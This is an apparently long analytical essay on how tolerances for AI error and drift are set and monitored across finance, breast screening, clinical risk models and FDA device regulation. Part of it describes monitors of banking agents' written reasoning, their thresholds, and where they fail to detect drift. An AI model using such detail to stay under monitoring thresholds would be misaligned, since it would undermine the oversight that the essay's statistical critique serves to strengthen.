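In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, discuss the 5% rule using the example of a company whose errors together overstate its net income by 4%. The company's managers and auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The staff reject this reasoning and write that exclusive reliance on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". They accept 5% as a first step, provided that a full analysis follows. The bulletin records how staff apply the law and is not a rule of the Commission.

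So GAAP contains no 5% threshold for Khatchadourian and Franco to borrow. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes GAAP, considered and rejected general numerical standards of materiality.

The SEC staff list circumstances in which a smaller error may be material, for example if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend, or conceals a breach of a loan agreement. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million and costs of $102 million, and a language model reports the revenue as $104 million. The 4% error is within a 5% tolerance, but it turns a $2 million loss into a $2 million profit.

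The staff also distinguish inherently imprecise estimates from items that a company can measure precisely. A revenue figure in a published filing is a fixed number, so nothing justifies even a 1% error when a model is asked to copy it. The right tolerance for copied figures is probably zero, as it already is for citations. Khatchadourian and Franco mention another financial benchmark, SEC-QA, that allows a margin of only 1%.

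Checking each number against its own tolerance also misses how errors add up. The SEC staff tell companies to consider each error alone and then all of them together, because several immaterial errors can combine to make the accounts misleading. They also warn about managers who overstate earnings by just less than a percentage threshold. A bank that checks hundreds of generated figures one at a time could pass them all, even if nearly every one was 4% too high.

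Companies do not treat 5% as a ceiling either. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, examined letters between companies and the SEC. In most of the cases, managers judged an error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin. The managers were defending their own accounts, so their judgements may have been generous. But they had to explain why the error did not matter, whereas an automated check passes or fails a number regardless of how it will be used.

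### Agents that reach the same decision by different routes

Many newer financial systems are agents, language models that look up data and act through software tools. Comparing their final answers can miss most of what changes between runs.

In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) gave two agents, based on GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 100 synthetic cases three times each. In half of the cases the agent had to assess a suspicious transaction, and in the other half a data error. For each case he calculated the share of runs that matched the most common decision. He did the same for the full sequence of tool calls, including their inputs and results.

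Decisions agreed 95% of the time for Terra and 94% for Sonnet, but the full sequences agreed only 52% and 45% of the time. With three runs, the lowest possible score is 33%, when all three differ. In one case, Sonnet used the same four tools in the same order each time, but one run searched the history with a different phrase and found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 earlier cases. Luckily, the missing record did not change the decision, and all three runs escalated the problem to a person.

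Some of the variation is harmless, because the measure also counts a reworded note to a colleague as a difference. So Khatchadourian treats a gap between the two scores as a reason to inspect a case, not as a measure of error or harm.

High agreement can also result from poor records. In a separate test, he deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs. Agreement remained perfect, because the same call was missing from every run of a case.

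The number of repeats matters too. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, describes a system that makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs all agree only 43% of the time. If a bank required unanimous decisions in 70% of cases, this system would typically pass with three repeats and fail with eight. Khatchadourian's protocol for such tests sets no "universal acceptance thresholds", which seems wiser than the 5% he and Franco proposed earlier.

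### Limits by risk tier for banking agents

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a monitor for the reasoning of banking agents. An agent might keep approving 73% of credit applications while its reasons for approving them change. A monitor that tracks only the approval rate would miss this change, and someone might later exploit the new reasoning.

They first sort agents into three tiers with a risk score:

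R = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tools

Impact scores range from 1 to 10 and autonomy scores from 1 to 5. The tools score has a cap of 20 and is higher for tools that can take irreversible actions. An agent that executes trades scores 35.2 out of 38 and is in tier 1, the riskiest. One that checks trading positions against limits scores 20 and is in tier 2, and one that feeds a status dashboard scores 1.6 and is in tier 3.

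The monitor works on the reasoning that an agent writes out before it acts. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, represents each piece of reasoning as an arrow of length 1, and texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Before deployment, the bank collects reasoning from validation runs, and people check at least 10% of it. The average direction of these arrows is the reference centroid, which serves as the reference profile. In production, the monitor averages the latest 100 pieces of reasoning in the same way and calculates

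D = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two averages. D is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so they treat a large D as a reason for review and not as proof that the agent has changed.

Narayanan and Nagaraj estimate the noise floor of D with a bootstrap, which repeatedly samples from the same data. They draw 500 pieces of reasoning from the validation set, allowing repeats, and average them to simulate the reference. They then draw another 100 to simulate the production window and calculate D between the two. After 1,000 repetitions, they set the limit, δ, so that only a chosen share of the results, the false-alarm budget, exceeds it.

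The bootstrap is "matched" because it draws samples of the same sizes as those in the real comparison. A common shortcut is to split the validation set in half and measure the deviation between the halves, which compares 250 samples with 250 when the set has 500. The average D for an unchanged agent is proportional to 1/n + 1/m, where n and m are the two sample sizes, and the same factor sets the noise floor of the population stability index. This factor is 0.008 for the two halves and 0.012 for the real comparison of 500 with 100, so the shortcut sets the limit too low. In the simulation, the shortcut gave false alarms for about 90% of unchanged tier-1 agents, although the budget was 5%.

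In tier 3, where the validation set has only 50 samples, the shortcut instead sets the limit too high. It compares 25 samples with 25, which gives a factor of 0.08, but the correct factor is 0.03. For one tier-3 agent, the limit was 0.126 instead of about 0.052, so the monitor recommended only a review when the drift was large enough that the agent should have been taken out of service.

### Review first, quarantine later

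When D is between δ and 1.5δ, the agent stays in service while a person reads a random sample of its recent reasoning. Above 1.5δ, the system quarantines the agent and blocks every other agent that depends on its output. The agent must then pass its full validation again.

The two stages limit the disruption from false alarms. If a single limit triggered quarantine, the bank would have to choose between often shutting down healthy agents and being slow to detect faulty ones. With two limits, most false alarms take up only a reviewer's time. A false quarantine would be more disruptive, since quarantining the trading agent in the simulation would stop six others.

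False quarantines would almost never happen in the simulation. If D follows a chi-square distribution, as it roughly should for the simulated data, a deviation of 1.5δ is more than six standard deviations above the average for an unchanged tier-1 agent. This is partly because the simulated reasoning varies in all 128 dimensions, so random variation largely averages out. If real reasoning varied mainly in ten dimensions, about one tier-1 check in 450 would lead to a false quarantine.

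An agent is also quarantined if its review is still unresolved after two days in tier 1, five in tier 2 or fourteen in tier 3. These deadlines do reflect the stakes, but a bank with too few reviewers would quarantine healthy agents because nobody had time to examine their false alarms.

### Whether the tighter limit reflects the stakes

Narayanan and Nagaraj's limits are about 0.02 in tier 1, 0.03 in tier 2 and 0.05 in tier 3. The sample sizes and false-alarm budgets are enough to reproduce this pattern, and the bootstrap uses no information about losses, so the smaller limits for the riskiest agents need not reflect a lower tolerance for drift. The calculated limits below use the chi-square approximation and assume that all agents' reasoning is equally varied. The tier-1 value is set to match the simulation, and the other two are calculated from it.

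| Tier | Validation samples (n) | 1/n + 1/100 | False-alarm budget | Calculated limit | Limits in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest risk) | 500 | 0.012 | 5% | 0.021 | 0.020–0.022 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.015 | 1% | 0.028 | 0.028–0.031 |
| 3 (lowest risk) | 50 | 0.030 | 10% | 0.050 | 0.045–0.054 |

If the dashboard agent had 500 validation samples and a 5% budget, its limit would be about 0.021, the same as the trading agent's. If the bank validated the trading agent on only 50 samples, that agent's limit would rise to about 0.05, although a bad trade would cost just as much. Like the recommended δ of the Population Resemblance Statistic, these limits depend mainly on the amount of data.

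The stakes do have an indirect influence, because Narayanan and Nagaraj require more validation samples for riskier agents. This sensibly lets the monitor detect smaller changes in those agents, but it doesn't establish how much drift a bank can accept. Adding even more validation samples would also have little effect. With a production window of 100, an unlimited number would only reduce the factor from 0.012 to 0.010. Increasing the window to 500 instead would reduce it to 0.004, though the monitor would then take longer to detect a sudden change.

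The false-alarm budgets don't follow risk either. Tier 3 has the largest and tier 2 the smallest. A larger budget allows a lower limit, so tier 1 should have the largest if missed drift does the most harm there. Narayanan and Nagaraj describe the budgets as a trade-off between the number of alerts and sensitivity, which doesn't explain this order. Their simulated bank has four agents in tier 1, six in tier 2 and seven in tier 3. If none of them changed, checking each agent once would produce about one false alarm on average, and nearly three-quarters of false alarms would come from tier 3, the least risky tier.

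The evidence that the monitor works is limited because all the data are synthetic and none came from a language model. Narayanan and Nagaraj generated random arrows around a direction for each of 17 agents, then shifted the arrows of seven agents far from their original direction. The monitor correctly recommended quarantine for those seven and passed the other ten. But D was 3.3 to 8.3 times the limit for the shifted agents, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor can detect changes near the limit, where detection is difficult. The absence of false alarms is also unremarkable, because with these budgets ten unchanged agents would all pass about 55% of the time.

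Real agents may be harder to monitor. Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that production data can change slowly or vary more extremely than the validation set, in which case the bootstrap would set the limit too low. To connect a limit to the stakes, a bank would need records of bad trades or credit decisions alongside the values of D that preceded them.

### Entropy limits for safety-critical systems

Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, proposes limits for language models in general. A classifier sorts a model's answers into five categories: helpful and aligned with the user's values, helpful but misaligned, correct refusal, unjustified refusal, and off-topic. If pᵢ is the share of answers in category i, the model's "ethical entropy" is

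S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

S is measured in nats, the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. It is zero if every answer is in the same category and reaches its maximum of 1.61 if the answers are spread evenly over all five.

Fadli's default alarm limit is a rise of 0.001 nats per step, where a step is one interaction with the model. He calls the limit a tunable parameter and suggests that safety-critical systems may need one below half the default (0.0005), while less important systems may tolerate twice the default (0.002). No data on injuries, financial losses or other harm support any of these values. His three case studies, all simulated, were a chat assistant, a self-driving car and a film recommender. For the car, he reports the entropy of its decisions at junctions but not the number of crashes.

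Entropy is also a poor measure of harm, because it depends on how varied the answers are and not on how bad they are. For 50 answers to the same prompt:

| Helpful and aligned | Helpful but misaligned | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 49 | 1 | 0.098 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 49 | 0.098 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 |

A model that changed overnight from always aligned to always misaligned would have the same entropy as before. The share of misaligned answers, which the classifier already provides, would show the change immediately.

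The limits also fit poorly with Fadli's own results. He reports that less-aligned models drifted by about 0.013 nats per step in simulations of 1,000 steps. Even if its entropy started at zero, a model drifting at this rate would reach the maximum of 1.61 nats after 124 steps, so the rate cannot have lasted for the whole simulation. In the chat case study, entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 nats over 500 interactions. Fadli presents this as a clear example of drift, but the average rise was 0.00072 nats per step, below his default limit.

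A per-step limit also means different things in different systems. A popular chat assistant may handle a million interactions a day, while a system that helps plan radiotherapy may handle twenty. At the same rate per step, the assistant would drift as far in a few seconds as the medical system would in a day, so the limit is a poor guide to how quickly anyone has to respond.

Fadli's published alert procedure has a more basic fault. It collects 50 answers to each new prompt, calculates their entropy, and raises an alert if the result differs from the previous prompt's by more than the limit. Different prompts produce different mixtures of answers, so a change of subject can trigger an alert even when the model has not changed.

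The check would give false alarms most of the time, even with identical prompts. Fadli found an average entropy of 0.12 nats in well-aligned models. If their answers fall into only two categories, about 2.6% are in the smaller one, or 1.3 out of 50 on average. One more or one fewer answer in that category typically changes the entropy by 0.05 to 0.1 nats, at least 25 times the loosest limit. The entropy stays within the limit only if two successive samples have the same number of answers in the smaller category, so about 73% of checks would raise an alert although nothing had changed. This rate is the same for all three limits, so a hospital that chose 0.0005 would get the same alerts as a film recommender that chose 0.002.

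With large enough samples, a monitor could distinguish between the limits. To detect a change in such a model 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would need about 1.3 million answers in each sample for a change of 0.002 nats and about 21 million for a change of 0.0005 nats.

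## Breast screening: setting a tolerance from patient harm

In breast screening, the harm from each kind of error is fairly clear. If a reader misses a cancer, the woman goes home untreated, and if a reader recalls a healthy woman, she has unnecessary tests and a worrying wait. A screening service can therefore try to derive its tolerance from harm, which none of the financial proposals did.

### A scanner update that tripled recalls

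In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (2023), De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues tested Mia, a commercial AI system from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 screens from NHS Grampian in Scotland. The women were about 50 to 70 years old and were screened between April 2016 and March 2019. Two people had read each woman's mammograms, and a third had settled any disagreement. Mia gives each set of images a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling the woman if the score reaches a cut-off. The study was retrospective, so these recommendations did not affect anyone's care.

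At Kheiron's standard cut-off of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the clinic had recalled 5.0%. Nobody had evaluated Mia on this scanner model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, so the researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 of the screens to set a local cut-off. At the new cut-off, 0.2938, Mia's recall rate jumped on different dates on different scanners, although Mia itself had not changed. The researchers found from the image headers, which hold technical details of each image, that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the scanners' software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

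| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First reader's sensitivity (share of cancers flagged) | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First reader's specificity (share of women without cancer cleared) | 95.1% | 95.6% |

The remedy was a separate cut-off for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. Few women with cancer had attended since the upgrade, so the researchers gave Kheiron 35 extra cancer cases to make the second cut-off more reliable. On the 45,444 screens Kheiron had not used for calibration, the two cut-offs reduced the recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%, but they also reduced the number of cancers Mia flagged from 298 to 277 of the 303 the clinic had found. That is about 760 fewer recalls for each additional cancer missed.

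Other AI systems can have trouble with the same scanner. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on screens of 115,973 women from five NHS services. It recalled 10.9% of women scanned on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those scanned on an older Hologic model.

### Which monitors would have caught the update

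A monitor that tracked patients' characteristics, such as age, would probably have missed the upgrade, because the patients did not change. A monitor that tracked the images might have caught it. Rotalinti and colleagues describe the upgrade as a change in pixel intensities, although de Vries and colleagues say only that it may have affected the images. But the clinic could not have determined from image statistics alone whether the change mattered. A simpler safeguard is to alert staff whenever a new software version appears in the image headers, though this works only for causes of drift that are recorded there.

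The clinic could not have relied on its readers to notice, because they performed as well as before. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* reports that five common image faults, simulated on 80 mammograms, affected two commercial AI systems more than they affected 13 expert radiologists.

Mia's recall rate would have revealed the problem quickly. Suppose one scanner's rate is normally 11% and jumps to 30% after an upgrade. With an alarm limit three standard deviations above normal, the first 100 women screened after the upgrade would trigger an alert 98% of the time. At the average volume in Grampian, one scanner scans 100 women in about ten days. The clinic would have to track each scanner's rate separately, because upgrading one of five equally busy scanners would raise the overall rate only from 11% to about 15%.

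The upgrade raised Mia's scores, so Mia flagged more women at the same cut-off, and its sensitivity presumably stayed the same or rose. Monitoring only missed cancers would therefore probably not have triggered an alert, even if a clinic's recalls had tripled.

### From harm to a tolerance

To derive a tolerance, a service first decides how much additional harm it could accept in a given period, H. If N is the number of cases in which an error could occur and h is the average harm per error, the largest acceptable rise in the error rate is

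τ = H / (N × h)

A hypothetical service screens 20,000 women a year, of whom 120 (6 in every 1,000) have cancer. It replaces one of its two human readers with an AI system and decides to accept at most two more women a year going home with an undetected cancer. If nobody else catches the cancers that the AI misses, h is 1 and the tolerance is 2/120, or 1.7 percentage points of sensitivity. If the human reader catches half of them, h is 0.5 and the tolerance doubles to 3.3 points, so the same software needs a tighter limit when it reads alone.

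False positives need their own calculation because they affect different women and do different harm. If the service's clinic can examine 400 more healthy women a year, the tolerance is 400/19,880, or a drop of about 2 percentage points in specificity. To use the formula, the service has to state how many additional missed cancers and unnecessary recalls it will accept.

Kelly and colleagues used a margin of 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity when they compared the AI with the first human reader. The trial's managers agreed the margin in advance. In their sample, this margin equals 100 women with cancer for sensitivity and about 5,700 women without cancer for specificity, so equal percentages don't represent equal harm. The AI did not need the allowance for sensitivity because it found more cancers than the first reader.

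A single tolerance for overall accuracy would be worse. Suppose the AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In 10,000 screens that include 60 cancers, it misses 6 and gives 497 false positives. If it missed all 60 cancers and gave the same number of false positives, its accuracy would fall by only 0.54 points, which is within a 1-point tolerance.

### Too few cancers to enforce the tolerance

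Suppose the AI's sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%. In 10,000 screens, 60 women have cancer, and the AI now misses nine of them instead of six. At the hypothetical service, the AI would miss six more cancers a year. Even if the human reader catches half of them, the added harm is more than the service agreed to accept.

The usual sample-size formula gives the number of confirmed cancers needed to detect the fall with 80% probability. If the service treats its reference rate as exactly known, the formula loses its factor of 2 and gives 7.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 280. The service has to screen about 47,000 women to find that many cancers. The table gives the equivalent figures for other measures.

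| Measure | Change to detect | Screens needed | Time at 20,000 screens a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 5.5% to 7.5% | about 1,000 | 19 days |
| Sensitivity | 90% to 85% | about 47,000 | 2.4 years |
| Sensitivity | 90% to 88.3% | about 420,000 | 21 years |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 screens | 5.4 to 5.1 | about 470,000 | 23 years |

The service can therefore enforce its 2-point tolerance for false positives within three weeks, but it would need 21 years of data to enforce the 1.7-point tolerance for missed cancers. Even the larger fall, to 85%, would cause about 14 more missed cancers by the time the service had screened 47,000 women.

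The recall rate is no substitute for sensitivity, because three more missed cancers in 10,000 screens lower it by only 0.03 percentage points, and detecting so small a change would take over four million screens. The cancer detection rate is easier to collect than sensitivity, because nobody has to find out which cancers the AI missed, but it is very noisy. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, a difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Three more missed cancers in 10,000 screens would lower a detection rate of 5.4 per 1,000 to 5.1, a fall of less than 6%, which even a study that large could easily miss.

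Outcomes also arrive late. Some missed cancers come to light only when a woman develops symptoms between screens, or at her next screen three years later. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months to include these cases. The Google system's sensitivity was 54% with these cancers included and 91% when they counted only cancers found at the original screen. A reference profile must specify which cancers it counts. The 91% figure is available much sooner, but it leaves out every cancer that the original readers missed. If the AI and its human readers began to miss the same kinds of cancer, a service relying on that figure would not find out until those cancers came to light later.

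Monitoring separate groups of women takes longer still. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. The number of examinations looks too low, because their services detected roughly 8 cancers per 1,000 screens, and at that rate it would take 19,000 to 25,000. Even 150 to 200 cancers would reveal a true 5-point fall only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 280.

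A hospital could test every update to the AI on a library of old mammograms with known cancers. This would quickly reveal a change in the AI itself, but it would not have revealed the problem in Grampian, because the old images would predate the scanner upgrade.

### Live monitoring at twelve sites

Kelly and colleagues also ran the Google system live at two London screening services with 12 sites between November 2023 and February 2024. The AI scored 9,266 cases, but its results did not affect anyone's care. The researchers had set the initial cut-offs with data from the retrospective study, most of it from 2016. Cancer outcomes were not yet available, so they monitored recall rates instead. They wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than 2 percentage points above the first human reader's. They also wanted the number of cases sent to arbitration, where further readers settle disagreements,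 to be less than 2.5 times the number with human readers alone.

After about two weeks, the AI's recall rates were well above the limit, and the researchers raised the cut-offs.

| | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, initial cut-off | 11.3% | 3.8% | 7.5 points |
| Service 1, adjusted cut-off | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 points |
| Service 2, initial cut-off | 12.3% | 5.3% | 7.0 points |
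| Service 2, adjusted cut-off | 10.0% | 4.7% | 5.3 points |

Service 1 now just met the limit. Service 2 still exceeded it by more than 3 points, so the adjustment only partly worked there.

Comparing the AI with a human reader is useful because a change in the mix of women affects both. But the human reader can drift too. Kelly and colleagues found that readers had become more specific than they were in the earlier data, especially at service 2. When readers recall fewer healthy women, the gap between them and the AI widens even if the AI has not changed.

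The number of additional cancers missed because of the higher cut-offs is unknown. The whole deployment included only 73 screen-detected cancers, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about 7 percentage points. The AI still ranked cancers above normal cases as well as it had in the retrospective study, which is reassuring. But raising a cut-off always risks missing more cancers, and if a monitor tracks only recalls, the change will look like an improvement.

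### What statistically valid monitoring can guarantee

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace sporadic manual checks with formal hypothesis tests. By "statistically valid" they mean methods with explicit guarantees on error rates, stated assumptions and reproducible results. They propose a sequence of tests:

1. The hospital tests whether the distribution of patients' data has changed. If it has outcome labels, it can also test whether the relation between data and outcomes has changed.
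2. If it finds a change, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than the tolerance. It can also test whether performance has dropped below a fixed minimum, such as a sensitivity of 85%.
3. It looks for groups of patients among whom errors have become more common, even if average performance is the same.

They recommend a permutation test for many of these comparisons. The analyst calculates a distance between the old and new data, then pools the data, splits them into two groups at random and recalculates the distance. The analyst repeats the random split perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of splits that give a distance at least as large as the original. If nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about 5% of the time, whichever distance the analyst uses.

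The guarantee assumes that all cases within each period come from the same distribution, which isn't true if a scanner gets new software halfway through. If the first test covers only patients' characteristics, it could also miss a scanner upgrade, and the hospital would never go on to test performance. Dolin and colleagues allow for this by letting hospitals test numerical summaries of the images as well.

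They treat the shortage of labels as an open problem and suggest two partial solutions. A hospital can use surrogate labels, such as billing codes, laboratory results, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. It can also have experts label the most informative cases. They warn that surrogates can be noisy and may become less reliable over time. Neither solution removes the main obstacle in breast screening, which is that few of the women screened have cancer.

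A valid test can therefore still miss falls in sensitivity that exceed the tolerance. Suppose the hypothetical service tests once a year for a fall of more than 2 points, with a 5% false-alarm rate. With 120 cancers, the test would detect a fall from 90% to 85% only about 28% of the time. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital has to balance false alarms, detection delay, the cost of labels and subgroup detail. Their approach makes these trade-offs explicit, which improves on informal checks.

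They also consider continual learning, in which a model updates itself as new data arrive. They object that it needs frequent labels and leaves regulators without a fixed version to examine. The model can also adapt to noise and lose accuracy without anyone noticing.

### Risk scores that drift while their rankings hold

Some clinical models estimate a patient's risk as a percentage that doctors act on. In calibration drift, these percentages become increasingly wrong, even if the model still ranks patients correctly. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happened to EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. The data cover 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

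| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed deaths | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Predicted divided by observed | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The c-statistic, which is the probability that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout the period with no systematic decline. Monitoring it alone would have missed the drift. If EuroSCORE overestimated every patient's risk in the same proportion, patients with a predicted risk just above 10% at the end of the period had a true risk of about 3.7%. A surgeon who declined to operate on patients with a predicted risk above 10% would have denied some of them an operation that might have helped them.

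Deaths in hospital are known quickly, unlike missed cancers. With about 2,400 operations a month nationally, one month of data would have been enough to show that even the initial predictions were too high.

The problem affects several types of model. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a study of models that predicted acute kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals. The researchers built the models with data from 2003 and followed them until 2012. Logistic regression, random forests and neural networks all increasingly overestimated the risk as the true rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, while their c-statistics stayed around 0.75. A hospital therefore needs separate limits for ranking and calibration. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* tracks both in hospital risk models.

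Successful treatment can also trigger a calibration alarm. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if doctors use a model to identify high-risk patients and treat them effectively, fewer of those patients will have the predicted outcome. The model will then appear to overestimate risk. If the hospital retrained the model on the new data, it could learn to classify these patients as low-risk, and they might stop receiving the care that protected them.

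### When a stricter limit does harm

Stricter limits are not always safer. Suppose the hypothetical service checks sensitivity every month and suspends the AI if it measures below 85%. The service sees about ten women with cancer a month, so two missed cancers are enough to trigger a suspension. If the true sensitivity is still 90%, the AI is suspended in 26% of months, or about three times a year. If it has really fallen to 85%, the AI is suspended in 46% of months. An alert is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed, and staff may start to ignore alerts after investigating several false alarms.

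Suspending the AI unnecessarily also harms patients. If the AI helps the service find one more cancer per 1,000 women, as in PRAIM, a month without it means 1.7 fewer cancers found. Three false alarms a year, each followed by a month's suspension, would leave about five cancers undetected, compared with six from the fall in sensitivity that the monitor is meant to catch. The benefit in PRAIM is uncertain because radiologists chose when to use the AI, but with a similar benefit, this monitor could do nearly as much harm as the drift.

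False positives from the AI can also wear staff down. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues, replacing the second human reader with AI cut readings before arbitration by 46% but increased arbitration readings by 60%. They warn that more false positives could reduce users' trust. If a scanner upgrade tripled the AI's recalls, arbitrators might get used to overruling it and do so even when it had found a cancer.

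This is a good argument against suspending an AI on weak evidence, but it doesn't justify a looser tolerance. The service can still set its limit at two additional missed cancers a year. When a monthly figure looks bad, the service can have doctors re-examine the missed cases and check for changes in equipment while the AI stays in use. Immediate suspension makes more sense after a jump in recalls like the one in Grampian, because 100 screens make a false alarm very unlikely.

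## Generative medical devices: how regulators link monitoring to risk

A hospital can choose its own tolerance for an AI system, as the hypothetical screening service did. In the United States, the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also agree on some limits before the system goes on sale as a medical device. Agreeing on limits in advance is harder for generative devices, which write text or hold conversations, because nobody can list every question they will receive or every change to their language model.

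### Limits agreed before sale

In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to a device after authorisation. Rotalinti and colleagues explain that the plan also covers how the manufacturer will validate each change and reverse an update that worsens performance. The manufacturer must submit the plan with its original application, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Fenwick, another law firm, writes in its summary *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* that changes within an approved plan need only internal documentation, while other changes need a further review or a new application.

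Suppose a company sells a tool that drafts reports on chest X-rays and mentions 95% of serious findings. Its plan allows retraining on images from new hospitals, provided that tests rule out a fall of more than 2 points from that 95%. This is an approval rule, so the burden of proof is on the company. If the retrained version is exactly as good as the original, the company needs about 730 X-rays with serious findings to have an 80% chance of passing, at a one-sided error rate of 5%. It also has to compare every new version with the authorised one, because small losses could add up to far more than 2 points if it compared each version only with the previous one.

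The plan sets a tolerance only for changes that the company makes. Patients, scanners and clinical practice change without anyone's approval.

### What should trigger a reassessment

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025) asked how people deal with these unplanned changes, including what triggers a more intensive evaluation of a device and how respondents define and respond to a decline in performance. The FDA proposed no answers and was particularly interested in methods already used at scale in clinics. It also treated "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing. This could cause confusion, because a manufacturer that checks only the inputs could truthfully report that it monitors drift.

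The FDA received more than 100 comments, and commenters disagreed about who should do the monitoring. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting after devices go on sale, medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for it, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules.

The companies' position has a weakness. Lenz, a device regulation expert at a law firm, points out that existing quality rules require new verification after release when the design changes, but a generative device's performance may drift without a distinct design change. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz suggests that the rules may need updating.

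Making manufacturers solely responsible would also leave gaps. A manufacturer may not know that a hospital has upgraded its scanners, as happened in Grampian, and a hospital may not know that the manufacturer's supplier has replaced a language model.

### The two axes of the 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative medical devices. The web page introducing the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. The page also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches under discussion.

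The paper sorts the functions of a device along two axes. The first is how independently the device acts, and Crowell & Moring list its four positions:

1. The device gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke.
2. It gives information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
3. It takes an action, such as prescribing a drug, under a clinician's supervision.
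4. It takes an action on its own.

The second axis is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output, and it can outweigh the first. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's account with many quotations from the paper, ranks advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy low and advice on adjusting insulin high, although both only give information. Among devices that act alone, it ranks one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat below one that orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

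The FDA would judge a device by what it does rather than its label. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive, and a conversation can shift from general information to instructions over several exchanges. For a tool that decides who needs urgent care, the FDA is considering both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals, because sending everyone to hospital also does harm.

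The axes fit the formula for a harm-based tolerance, which divides the additional harm a service will accept by the number of cases times the average harm per error. People catch fewer errors when there is less supervision, and each uncaught error does more damage when the consequences are more serious. Both raise the average harm per error and so lower the tolerance. But the axes leave out the number of cases, so two devices in the same position on the grid could need very different tolerances if one is used for 1,000 patients a year and the other for a million.

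### An X-ray tool with and without a radiologist

Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two devices that draft X-ray reports for a radiologist to check, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. Both received the FDA's breakthrough designation in 2026. The designation is meant to speed up development and review, but it does not authorise sale.

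A hypothetical hospital shows how much that check matters. Each year it X-rays 2,000 patients who have a serious finding, and its tool omits 5% of those findings. The hospital will accept at most five more untreated patients a year because of omissions. In one version, a radiologist reviews each draft and catches 90% of the omissions. In the other, the tool issues the final report alone. The calculation assumes the 5% rate is known exactly.

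| | Radiologist reviews the draft | Tool issues the report alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of omissions that nobody catches | 10% | 100% |
| Tolerance (rise in the omission rate) | 2.5 points | 0.25 points |
| Serious findings needed to detect a rise of that size | about 600 | about 60,000 |
| Time to collect them | under 4 months | about 30 years |

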